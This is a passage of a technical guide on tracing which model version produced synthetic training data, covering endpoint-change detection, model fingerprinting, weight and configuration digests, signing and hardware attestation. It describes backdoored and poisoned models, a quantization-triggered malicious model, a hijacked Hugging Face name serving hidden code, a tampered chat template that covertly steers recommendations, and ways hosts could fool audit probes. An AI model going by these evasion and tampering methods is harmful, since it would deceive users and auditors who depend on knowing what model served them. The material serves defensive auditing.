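Log probability tracking detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was much harder for every method to detect, because it changes the weights far less. In the smallest Qwen model, one LoRA step changed them by about a three-thousandth as much as one ordinary step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to match one ordinary step. A lightly trained adapter could therefore escape notice, although an attacker would probably train one for longer. The TinyChange benchmark contains no backdoors or altered system prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the test detects those.

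Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed any. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

They found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints, including `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Ristea and Mavroudis later collected 129 backend labels under that name in two months. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many label changes barely affect the answers. The monitoring also reported a change only at 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so it may have missed smaller shifts.

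The main limitation of this method is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them. Newer models may offer neither log probabilities nor a choice of temperature, so a team using GPT-6 Astra should check for both before relying on a test that needs them.

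### Comparing text with a trusted copy

Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2024, needs only the text of the answers. The team sends each prompt many times to both the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model. It then compares pairs of answers position by position to measure their similarity. Let *A* be the average similarity between two of the endpoint's answers, *B* the average between two of the trusted copy's, and *C* the average between one answer from each. If the endpoint and the trusted copy run the same model in the same way, *A* + *B* − 2*C* should be close to zero. The p-value again comes from shuffling the answers between the two groups.

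Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers than Meta's published weights. The result covers only endpoints offered in 2024, and it doesn't show that the hosts of those 11 had substituted another model, since a host that compresses the weights to save money can fail the same test.

The test is also sensitive to system prompts and settings. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran it on genuine endpoints after adding role prompts, changing the temperature or inserting retrieved documents, and the test reported a difference in 29 of 30 trials. These are false alarms for someone checking whether a reseller is honest, but a team worried about a tampered wrapper needs a test that detects such changes.

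### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Bruckner compared 165 models on ten small tasks, such as naming a color or flipping a coin, in four languages. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44. The test checks whether an endpoint serves the model it names by measuring the distance between the endpoint's answer frequencies and those of a trusted copy. If the distance is above a threshold, the endpoint fails. Bruckner reports the error rate at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts others. This rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 requests.

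With an error rate of 7.3%, a single alarm is weak evidence when most endpoints serve the right model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong one. The test would flag about 46 of them, but it would also flag about 69 endpoints that serve the right model, so 60% of the alarms would be false. An alarm should therefore lead to another test rather than an accusation.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) profiles 94 models, including GPT-6 Astra, by counting how often each model gives each answer to 96 questions such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." The scoring formula adds 0.1 to every count so that an answer a model has never given before doesn't rule it out. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in 7 of 8 tries and another in none of 8, and the profiled models gave few enough different answers that the formula adds 1 to each total. The probabilities of "petrichor" are then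 7.1/9 and 0.1/9, so a single "petrichor" favors the first model by 71 to 1. Each model's score is the product of its probabilities across all the questions, and the test picks the model with the highest score.

The accuracy depends mostly on the number of answers:

| Questions, asked once each | Correct model | Correct family |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
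| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Parikh also tested ten of the models on another host, under code names, and identified all ten with the full set of questions and eight with the best 20.

Reasoning can interfere with these tests. Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, because their final word comes from a different process than an immediate reply. Parikh kept each model's default reasoning setting, so a later test with reasoning turned off might not match the profile.

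### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues ask models about facts obscure enough that different models disagree but familiar enough that a single model repeats its own answer. For example, when asked for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, GPT-5.4 gave 126 °C. A wrong answer also helps to distinguish a model if the model gives it repeatedly.

The method, called KBF, first asks the trusted endpoint to propose such facts and keeps those it answers consistently. It then asks them again to measure how often the trusted endpoint disagrees with its own stored answers. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 4.3% of 681 questions. To allow for chance, KBF takes a 99% upper bound on that rate, here about 6.4%, and tests whether a suspect endpoint disagrees with the stored answers more often than that. The bound allows about 44 mismatches, and one reseller's version of Opus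 4.6 had about 134, or 19.7%.

In tests on 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and it gave no false alarms in 16 repeats with the genuine model. It also passed the 30 trials with altered prompts and settings that Model Equality Testing failed, and it flagged none of nine hosts that served compressed weights. Fang and colleagues adapted the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

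The KBF paper left out substitutions by more expensive models because a dishonest reseller has little reason to make them. A team tracing its data can't ignore these, since a provider may redirect a retired name to a stronger successor. KBF missed 13 of these 85 upgrades, 10 of them when the named model was GPT-4.1-nano. A stronger model often correctly answers questions at the edge of a weaker model's knowledge, so its answers can match the weaker model's.

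KBF can also detect partial substitution, but only when it is fairly common. In simulations with recorded answers, two rounds of questions gave a 95% chance of detection once a cheap substitute handled 15 to 34% of requests, depending on the models. For substitutes closer in quality, the range was 22 to 55%.

One audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, not counting the work of building its question set. Question sets can last for months, but not indefinitely. After 179 days, 10 of 11 endpoints still matched their original answers, but GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

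### What audits of resellers and routers found

Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, cites a 45.83% failure rate as evidence that advertised model names can't be trusted. The figure comes from *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of "shadow APIs" by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). These third-party services sell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, often in countries where those companies don't sell it, without documenting where they send requests. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers.

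Zhang and colleagues checked eight models at three of these services, 24 endpoints in all. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. The three services were popular, easy to access and offered all eight models, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend the result to the other 14.

Some of the failures could be false alarms. LLMmap, the fingerprinting method Zhang and colleagues used, compares a model's answers to specially written questions with stored profiles. When Fang and colleagues tried it on 16 genuine endpoints, it rejected five. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail, although Zhang and colleagues trained their own profiles and may have had fewer errors. Their benchmark results are harder to dismiss. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google's API and about 37% through all three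 shadow APIs.

| Audit | Endpoints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31 for Llama models | 11 differed from Meta's weights |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 24 at three shadow APIs | 11 failed, 3 more deviated |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 28 at six resellers | 7 inconsistent with the named model |
| Parikh, 2026 | 96 for open models on OpenRouter | 4 didn't match the named model |

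These audits don't show that providers have become more honest since 2024, because they covered different services and used tests of different sensitivity. The choice of test also affected Parikh's results. When he compared each of the 96 endpoints with other hosts of the same model, 22 differed from the rest, but 18 of those 22 still matched the model they named.

Six of the seven endpoints flagged in Fang and colleagues' audit of resellers were for Claude models. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and KBF flagged five of the cheaper versions but only one of the more expensive ones. Fang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause in any of these cases.

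Parikh investigated his four mismatches further and found only one clear substitution. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers typical of Gemma 4, a Google model, and sometimes called itself Gemma. Models split text into tokens differently, and the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages. Those counts match Gemma 4 exactly, whereas Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't explain the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter's listings.

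This one endpoint could have affected many customers, because OpenRouter's default routing sent it four of Parikh's ten test calls for Maverick on the day of the audit. A team generating data through this routing could have received a large share of its rows from Gemma 4 under Maverick's name. If the team had stored the host and the number of input tokens for each row, it could now search for the affected rows, so the token count is worth adding to the lineage record.

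Different models' token counts can agree by chance on short prompts. Xi compared an anonymous model's token counts with those of several candidates. On short questions, three unrelated models differed from it by a constant or nearly constant number of tokens, which could have been mistaken for a match. On longer texts, their differences varied, while the difference for GLM-5.3 stayed at exactly 75 tokens throughout. The developer later revealed that the anonymous model was GLM-5.3-Flash.

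### Why a mismatch may not identify the version

All these methods distinguish model families better than they distinguish versions within a family. In Parikh's tests with all 96 questions, every error confused related models. Xi couldn't tell GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by token counts because both split text the same way, so he needed other evidence, such as the maximum text length the model accepted. This matters because a compromised teacher version is often closely related to the sound one, perhaps the same model a few weeks later.

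In Parikh's unresolved cases, either a different model or a changed prompt or setting could explain the answers. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 answered more like a later release, Mistral Small 2603. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the older name, or a short hidden prompt may have changed the original model's answers. The two releases split text into the same tokens, so billed token counts couldn't show which one was served. One host's Kimi K2.5 answered like its predecessor, Kimi K2, but other hosts' versions of K2.5 did the same when Parikh turned reasoning off, so he concluded that a setting was the likely cause.

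A method that always picks the closest known model will give a wrong answer when the true model isn't among its profiles. One endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash matched Qwen 3.8 27B on one day and Grok 4.5 four days later, which suggests that neither match was right. The team can conclude that the endpoint didn't behave like the model it was sold as, but it should record the actual model as unknown. Xi likewise treats "cannot attribute" as a valid audit result.

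An unannounced update creates the same problem, because nobody outside the provider has a profile of the new version. In a change test, the team can label the new version by date, as with the unnamed models behind `chat-latest`, and compare later answers with that version's answers.

Two models can give the same probe answers and still differ on a prompt that contains a backdoor trigger. Passing a probe test makes it less likely that someone replaced the whole model, but it gives little evidence about hidden behavior that the probes don't test.

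### Public and private probes

A host that knows the test questions can cheat by sending only those questions to the genuine model, storing the expected answers in a hidden prompt, or training a cheaper model to imitate those answers. All of Parikh's questions are public, as is the letter "x" used in Chauvin's test. Cai and colleagues argued in 2025 that checks based only on a model's outputs are unreliable and that customers need evidence from protected hardware instead.

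Keeping the probes secret makes cheating harder. Parikh suggests holding a changing reserve of secret questions, which may work because almost any 40 of his questions identified the right model 89 to 94% of the time. He hasn't tested this against a dishonest host. KBF can generate a fresh set of questions for each model, and Fang and colleagues also rewrote the questions as ordinary requests and sent them one at a time. This version still detected all ten substitutions they tried and raised no false alarms in five tests. They don't claim it would work against a host that recognized every probe.

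The probes are harder to keep secret from the model's own developer, because the team has to send them to the developer to get the trusted answers. The developer then has both the questions and the answers in its logs. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a provider that deliberately tunes a changed system to pass the tests it expects. They conclude that even unlimited access to the API might not reveal the change. Most updates aren't meant to deceive, though, so public probes are adequate for detecting them.

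The team can make its probes less obvious by taking some of them from the prompts it uses to generate data. It can resend these at random times among its normal requests and keep the repeated answers out of the training set.

### A schedule for storing probe answers

The team should collect probe answers while it generates the data. A later test shows how the endpoint behaves at the time of the test, and the provider may have replaced the model or closed the service by then. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper.

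An affordable schedule for a run lasting several months uses a full set of 40 one-word questions, asked four times each, and five questions on which the model's answers are split, asked 200 times each.

| When | What to send | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| On two separate days before the run | The full set | Measures how much the answers vary when nothing is known to have changed |
| Every hour, if the API returns log probabilities | The letter "x", with one token of output | Detects small changes, usually within about a day |
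| Every day | The 40 questions, once each | Detects replacement by a different model |
| Every week | The five questions, 200 times each | Detects smaller shifts in the answers |
| After an announced change, a new returned model name or an alarm | The full set, then again the next day | Confirms the change |
| On the last day, and before the provider retires the name | The full set and the private probes | Keeps a reference for when the model is gone |

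The daily and weekly probes total 1,280 requests a week. At the average price Parikh paid for his audit of open models, they would cost about 25 cents a week. Probing an expensive model that reasons before answering would cost considerably more.

The team should combine the five weekly questions in a single test, shuffling the answers within each question, because five separate tests would give five chances of a false alarm. It should compare each week's answers with both the previous week's and the original baseline, because a slow drift may be too small to notice from one week to the next.

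The probes should use the same account, region, service tier, gateway and reasoning setting as the data generation. Otherwise, a provider could change the configuration that generates the data without changing the one that answers the probes. The team should ask the one-word questions without a system prompt, because Parikh built his profiles that way. It should also send some of the weekly probes with the prompt it uses for generation.

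The team should record the same details for each probe answer as for a row of data, plus the exact question. It should also save the raw text of the reply, not just the test result, so that a later reader can apply a better test.

The longer the interval between tests, the more rows could have come from either version when a change is detected. At 1,000 rows a day, a change that only the weekly test detects leaves about 7,000 such rows, while one that the daily questions detect leaves about 1,000. If the team runs neither for two months and then finds a difference, about 60,000 rows are in doubt, and later tests cannot narrow down when the change happened.

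## Identifiers that fix an exact model version

Probe answers can narrow a row's source to a family of models and a range of dates. To match the row with one checkpoint or one serving configuration, a team needs an identifier that belongs to that version alone. A good identifier passes six tests:

- No two versions share it.
- Nobody can move it to another version later.
- It is fine enough to separate a faulty version from a sound one.
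- Each response carries it or has a firm link to it.
- An outsider can check it without taking the provider's word.
- It still works years later, after the provider has retired the model.

The table applies these tests to the identifiers a team might store. A weights digest covers only the model's weights, while a configuration digest also covers the prompt, template and software used with them.

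| Identifier | Unique | Unchangeable | Fine enough | Tied to each response | Checkable by an outsider | Usable years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | No | No | No | As the name requested | No | With a dated changelog |
| Snapshot name | Yes | By the provider's promise | For weights only | If the API returns it | No | If someone saved the naming rules |
| Request ID | Yes | Yes | If the provider logged enough | Yes | No | Until the provider deletes its logs |
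| Behavioral fingerprint | No | No | For families more than versions | No | Yes | With saved answers |
| Weights digest | Yes | Yes | For weights only | No | With the files | With the files |
| Configuration digest | Yes | Yes | For every part it covers | No | With the files | With the files |
| Attested response | Yes | Yes | For every part the hardware measured | Yes | Yes, trusting the hardware maker | With the saved report and keys |

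A team that runs an open model on its own machines can have its program compute the digests when it loads the model and write them into each row's record.

### Names and commits on Hugging Face

Many teams download open models from Hugging Face, where each model is a Git repository named in the form `author/model`. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, downloading by this name alone gets the newest files on the main branch. The `revision` option selects a particular branch, tag or commit, and a commit requires the full hash rather than the 7-character short form.

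Only the commit hash is a safe identifier, as in any Git repository. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security mistakes, has a rule (B615) that flags both `revision="main"` and `revision="v1.0.0"`, because an attacker could replace the files that a branch or tag points to.

An `author/model` name can also pass to a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an organization deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name and upload a different model under it. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both still offered models whose authors no longer existed on Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano registered one such name from each catalog and uploaded a model with hidden code, which gave them access to the machine that loaded it. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for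 models without an author and blocks their deployment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register.

Whether the team can notice the takeover depends on what happened to the original model. If the author deleted the account, downloads fail until the attacker registers the name, so the team's logs should show an outage. If the author first transferred the model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects the old name and the team's program keeps working. An attacker who then registers the old name breaks the redirect, and the program starts downloading the attacker's model without interruption. A dataset labelled only with the old name could contain rows from both models, which the commit hashes would tell apart.

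A lineage record needs more than a commit hash. The hash covers the whole repository, so it changes when somebody corrects the README, even if the weights stay the same. It also doesn't identify which weight file the team loaded. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* lists 11 model files under one commit of the GPT-2 repository, including a 548.1 MB file in the common safetensors format and a 125.2 MB file with "8bits" in its name. Two teams could therefore record the same commit but generate data with different weights.

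The team should therefore store the commit together with a digest of each file it used. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, which documents an older version of its download library, the site stores large files under their SHA-256 digests and small ones under Git's SHA-1 digests. SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function that turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters. The team should still compute the digests from its own copies, because a file can change after the download.

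### Building the two digests

For an open model, the team can build both identifiers in five steps:

1. Compute the SHA-256 digest of every weight file that the engine loads. (The engine is the program that runs the model.)
2. List the file names and digests, sorted by name.
3. Hash this list to get the weights digest, *W*.
4. Make a second list containing *W*, the digests of the tokenizer files, chat template, adapter and system prompt, the quantization method, and the engine's name and version. (Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory.)
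5. Hash the second list to get the configuration digest, *C*.

Let *f*₁ to *f*ₖ be the weight files, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ their names, and *H* the hash function. Then

*W* = *H*(*n*₁, *H*(*f*₁), …, *n*ₖ, *H*(*f*ₖ))

*C* = *H*(*W*, *H*(tokenizer), *H*(template), *H*(adapter), *H*(system prompt), quantization, engine).

Each line of the lists needs a label and a fixed position, since the same values in another order would give another digest. If the model has no adapter, the adapter line should contain "none", so that later readers can distinguish a missing adapter from a missing record. The team should also keep the lists themselves, because two different values of *C* don't show which part changed.

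Suppose a team generates 60,000 rows with an open model. After row 40,000, somebody with access to the server edits the chat template so that it adds a hidden sentence to every conversation, telling the model to recommend a particular software package. With invented digests, the team's lists would contain:

| Part | Rows 1–40,000 | Rows 40,001–60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights digest (*W*) | `9f2c...` | `9f2c...` |
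| Tokenizer | `51aa...` | `51aa...` |
| Chat template | `c3e0...` | `7b14...` |
| Adapter | none | none |
| System prompt | `08d6...` | `08d6...` |
| Quantization | none | none |
| Engine | version 4.2.0 | version 4.2.0 |
| Configuration digest (*C*) | `e871...` | `20d5...` |

If the team had stored only *W*, it would see that the digest matches the publisher's and might clear all 60,000 rows. A search for `20d5...` finds the 20,000 affected rows.

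The weights digest is the better search key if the fault is in the checkpoint. A search for `9f2c...` finds all 60,000 rows at once, regardless of template. The publisher of a poisoned model can announce its weights digest but can't know the configuration digests, because each team has its own prompts and settings.

The team has to hash the chat template that the engine actually applies. Many repositories keep the template in the tokenizer's configuration file, but an operator can usually override it when starting the engine. An override changes the text the model receives but leaves the repository's files and their digests the same.

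### The same weights in another format

A file digest depends on how a program arranged the bytes as well as on the numbers they represent. A weight file normally contains the names and positions of its tensors (the tables of numbers that make up the model), and each format arranges them differently. In the GPT-2 repository, the files for PyTorch, TensorFlow and Rust programs are 548.1, 497.9 and 702.5 MB, so their digests would differ even if every weight were identical. Splitting one large file into several smaller ones also changes the digest.

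Changing the number format has the same effect. In hexadecimal, 0.5 is `3F00` in the 16-bit bf16 format and `3F000000` in the usual 32-bit format, so converting a bf16 model to 32 bits changes all of its digests even though its values stay the same.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes hashing the tensors instead of the files. A program reads the tensors in an agreed order and hashes only their contents, so the file's layout doesn't affect the hash. The program would also have to convert the numbers to one agreed format before hashing them.

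For very large models, Sharif suggests a Merkle tree. The program hashes each layer separately, then hashes the results in pairs until only one digest remains. With four layers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the final digest is *H*(*H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)), *H*(*H*(*c*), *H*(*d*))). If two versions differ, comparing the intermediate digests shows which layers changed. This could help a team tell whether an update retrained the whole model or only a few layers.

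Unlike a change of format, quantization rounds the weights to new values, so a quantized copy needs its own weights digest and a link to the model it came from. Sharif's proposed record contains both digests, the quantization tool and its digest, and the rounding error in each layer. Tracing needs to distinguish the two versions because a fault can exist in only one of them. Sharif cites an attack in which a model seemed harmless at full precision but became malicious after quantization, with a success rate of 88.7%. A team that had used the full-precision version of such a model could keep the rows it generated.

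### How much detail the configuration digest should cover

A configuration digest that covers everything, including chips, drivers and regions, can give one teacher many identities. If a host serves a model on five types of chip, with four driver versions, in twelve regions, the same teacher could have 240 identities. These would be as little help in finding a faulty version as OpenAI's backend labels.

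The digest should cover the parts that somebody deliberately chose and that can change the meaning of an answer: the prompt, template, adapter, quantization method and engine version. The case for including the engine version is weaker, since many updates barely affect the answers. But engines also contain the sampling code, and a bug there can corrupt answers, as one did for some Claude models in 2025.

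Hardware can also have faults, so the team should store the chip type, driver version and region as ordinary fields beside the two digests. If one of them appears in a notice, the team can search for it without having split the teacher into hundreds of identities beforehand.

### Who published the files

A matching digest shows that two copies are the same, but not who made them. An attacker who took over an abandoned Hugging Face name could publish accurate digests of a malicious model. A digital signature ties the files to a publisher. The publisher signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the publisher's public key.

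In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature file lists every file in a bundle with its digest, and one signature covers the whole list. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. A configuration digest needs nearly the same items. A team could add a text file with the engine version and quantization method to the bundle, so that the signature covers them as well.

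Signing keys can expire or leak, which is a problem for a dataset that people may use for many years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way around this, in which a certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the signature to the publisher's account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record of signing events. Even after the certificate expires, anyone can use the log to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The log also makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name, because the company can watch for unexpected signatures.

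The tools already work for published weights. IBM's *Signature verification* gives a command for checking its Granite models against an IBM email identity. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, reports that Nvidia's model catalog and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. When checking a signature, the team has to name the identity it expects, because an attacker can also sign a malicious model, and a check that accepts any valid signature would pass it.

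A signature also doesn't make the model safe. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes an integrity claim as a party's statement that a model has a certain digest, and leaves users to decide which parties to trust. If somebody poisoned the training data before the publisher signed the model, the signature would still be valid. It would be useful once the poisoning was discovered, because the publisher could name the exact files it was withdrawing.

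### What the provider of a closed model could offer

A customer of a closed model has no files to hash, so any stronger identifier has to come from the provider. The options differ in cost and in what the customer must accept without checking.

| Method | Cost | What the customer has to trust | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights digest | Very low | The provider serves the weights it hashed | Needs only existing tools |
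| Signed response | Low | The provider signs a true statement each time | A 2026 proposal |
| Attested response | High | The hardware maker and the provider's setup | Not yet routine at large providers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Very high | The proof system and the published digest | Research |
| Activation check | Moderate | The person who reruns the text with the weights | Mainly open models |
| Ellipse signature | Low for the provider | Everyone who holds the secret ellipse | A few models that return log probabilities |

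**A published digest** would be the easiest step. On the day a provider releases a snapshot, it could publish a 64-character digest of the weights and keep the weights private, since nobody can reconstruct them from the digest. If the provider later gave the weights to an auditor, the auditor could confirm that they were the ones released under that name. Including the digest in a fault notice would also settle whether two names on different cloud services refer to the same checkpoint. The digest wouldn't prove that the servers were running those weights when they generated a particular row.

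European rules come close to recommending this. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a model documentation form with an entry on authenticity. The suggested evidence is a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, and the endpoint's address if it offers the model as a service. An address is far weaker than a hash for tracing because it can stay the same through every update.

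**Signed responses** would link an identifier to each row. Sharif's proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. For every answer, the server would sign a short record containing:

- digests of the answer and of the customer's prompt
- the model's name, version and weights digest
- an identifier for the deployment
- the time and a number that is never reused

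The server would send the signature with the response, and the customer would check it with a public key from the provider's website. If the provider later denied that a certain model had written a row, the customer could show the signature.

Sharif, who works for a security vendor, says that no production system signs its outputs in this way. The draft is one person's work in progress and expires on 2 October 2026, so a team can't base its plans on it.

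The design also works better for checking answers as they arrive than for checking old datasets. Sharif recommends removing a retired key from the provider's website after 30 days, though the provider would keep it in an archive. A team should therefore check each signature on arrival and save the public key with the dataset. The team also has to keep the raw text, because the signature covers the exact bytes of the answer. If its program removes a trailing space and saves only the result, the check will fail. For a streamed answer, the signature arrives in the final message, so a program that stops reading early would miss it.

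To cover a tampered prompt or adapter as well, the provider would have to sign a configuration digest instead of a weights digest. Even then, a dishonest provider could sign a false value.

### Proof from protected hardware

Attestation reduces the need to trust the provider. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator can't normally read or change. The process has four steps:

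1. The protected area loads the software and weights and computes their digests.
2. It creates a signing key that never leaves the hardware.
3. The hardware produces a report tying the public half of that key to the digests. A key from the chip's maker vouches for the report.
4. The server signs each response with the private half.

A customer who checks the report and the signature knows that the response came from the software and weights described in the report. If the provider changes anything the hardware measures, the report changes too. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that attestation can expose even a concealed update tuned to pass every probe, because it ties the response to the configuration and doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

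This conclusion depends on Ristea and Mavroudis's assumption that the provider configures the protected hardware correctly and can't tamper with signed outputs afterwards. A provider that controlled the whole attestation process could defeat it. The measurement also has to cover every component that affects the output. If a classifier outside the protected area sends some requests to another model, an attestation for the first model doesn't cover those requests.

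The main obstacle to attestation is cost. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it requires special hardware, engineering work and a key management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services at commercial scale. They think the case for attestation is strongest in regulatory audits, where a provider has a reason to cooperate. A company that sells training data might have a similar reason if its customers demanded attestation.

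The digest in a report doesn't identify a release on its own. If the provider never published which release the digest belongs to, the team could still group its rows by digest, but it would need a notice that used the same digest to find out which group was compromised.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a provider prove mathematically that a computation used weights with a certain digest, without revealing the weights. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider's machines or a chip maker. However, producing both the answer and the proof takes much more computation than producing the answer alone. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the method as an active area of research. It is not yet realistic for millions of synthetic rows.

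**Activation checks** take less computation but need a second copy of the model. In TOPLOC, published in 2025, the provider saves a compact summary of some of the model's internal values as it generates the answer. A checker with the same weights then runs the prompt and finished answer through the model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens together. DiFR, also from 2025, can check the text itself by comparing the provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose using the same random seed.

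Both methods suit a team that rents an open model from a host, because the team can download the weights and check a sample of its rows. With a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights could run this check. After an incident, an investigator could also test an old row against two candidate checkpoints, but only if the provider saved the summaries, or the team saved the seeds and settings, when the row was generated.

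### The ellipse in a model's probabilities

A closed model's log probabilities contain a mark that the provider doesn't have to add. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) derive it from the model's final layers in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Just before choosing a token, nearly every current model rescales its internal list of *d* numbers to a standard length, so every possible list lies on a sphere in *d* dimensions. The final layer then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, which stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse. Each model has its own matrix and therefore its own ellipse.

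To check an output, a verifier reverses the model's stretching and rotation and measures the length of the result. If the output came from that model, the length is 1. In a simplified two-dimensional example, suppose model A stretches the circle by 3 in one direction and 2 in the other. Reversing this turns the output (1.8, 1.6) into (0.6, 0.8), which has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. If model B stretches by 2.5 in both directions, reversing that turns the same output into (0.72, 0.64), which has length of about 0.96, so the output didn't come from model B.

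Finlayson and colleagues tested this on outputs from four open model families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. Using the probabilities from a single token, the check also separated the finished Olmo 2 model from its second-to-last checkpoint, a much finer distinction than the probe tests could make reliably.

Faking the mark is hard without the model's weights. An attacker would first have to work out the ellipse from about *d*(*d* + 3)/2 of the model's outputs, which is 8,394,752 for Llama 3 8B, where *d* is 4,096. At September 2025 prices, collecting enough data would have cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's smallest model and over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fitting the ellipse is harder still, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of *d*, so doubling *d* multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues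 estimate that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but warn that this is a rough extrapolation and that a faster method may exist.

The check has serious limits for tracing a dataset. The verifier needs log probabilities for at least *d* tokens at one step, but an ordinary dataset contains only text. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to log probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds.

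Anyone who can use the ellipse to check an output can also fake one, so the provider could safely share the ellipse only with a trusted third party. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring this, so that the third party could settle disputes about whether a model wrote a harmful answer. Someone could also save genuine probabilities from many answers and splice them into a text the model never wrote. The third party could look for breaks between the spliced pieces, because log probabilities reveal a good deal about the text that came before them.

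The formula for the ellipse uses only the model's final layers, so the ellipse stays the same if an attacker poisons the model with an adapter that changes only earlier layers, or edits the system prompt. The ellipse is good evidence of which model wrote an answer, but it can't replace a weights digest, let alone a configuration digest.

### Keeping the weights

A digest can confirm that a file is the right one, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. Suppose researchers discover in 2029 that a 2026 model has a backdoor that certain prompts trigger. To check a related checkpoint for the same backdoor, a team would have to run it, which they couldn't do if only its digest survived.

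For an open model, the team can keep its own copy. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this for sensitive uses, after a security scan, because it also protects against changes to the original repository. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB and a 70-billion-parameter model about 140 GB. The team should save the tokenizer, template, adapter and engine with the weights. Without these, a later reader could load the right checkpoint but not be able to reproduce the configuration.

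With a closed model, the team depends on the provider. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That would let Anthropic test an old Claude model after a new kind of fault was discovered. The commitment doesn't guarantee customers access to a retired model. It also concerns the weights, so the classifiers, prompts and sampling code used with them could still be lost.

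A team buying a large amount of synthetic data could ask that its contract also include the teacher's weights digest, a promise to keep the weights and serving configuration for a stated number of years, and the right to have an auditor run them. If the provider deletes the weights anyway, the team can still use the digest to match its rows to a notice about that version.

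## Finding the affected rows when a teacher version turns out to be compromised

When a provider announces that one version of a model was compromised, a team that used its answers as training data should take these steps:

1. Work out which names, dates, services and kinds of request the notice covers.
2. Find the records that match.
3. Mark every row as affected, cleared or undecidable.
4. Ask the provider to look up the request IDs of the undecidable rows before it deletes its logs.
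5. Remove or regenerate rows, and decide whether to retrain the students.

The team should stop training on the suspect rows at once, but set them aside rather than delete them, because the provider may revise its notice.

### Reading the notice

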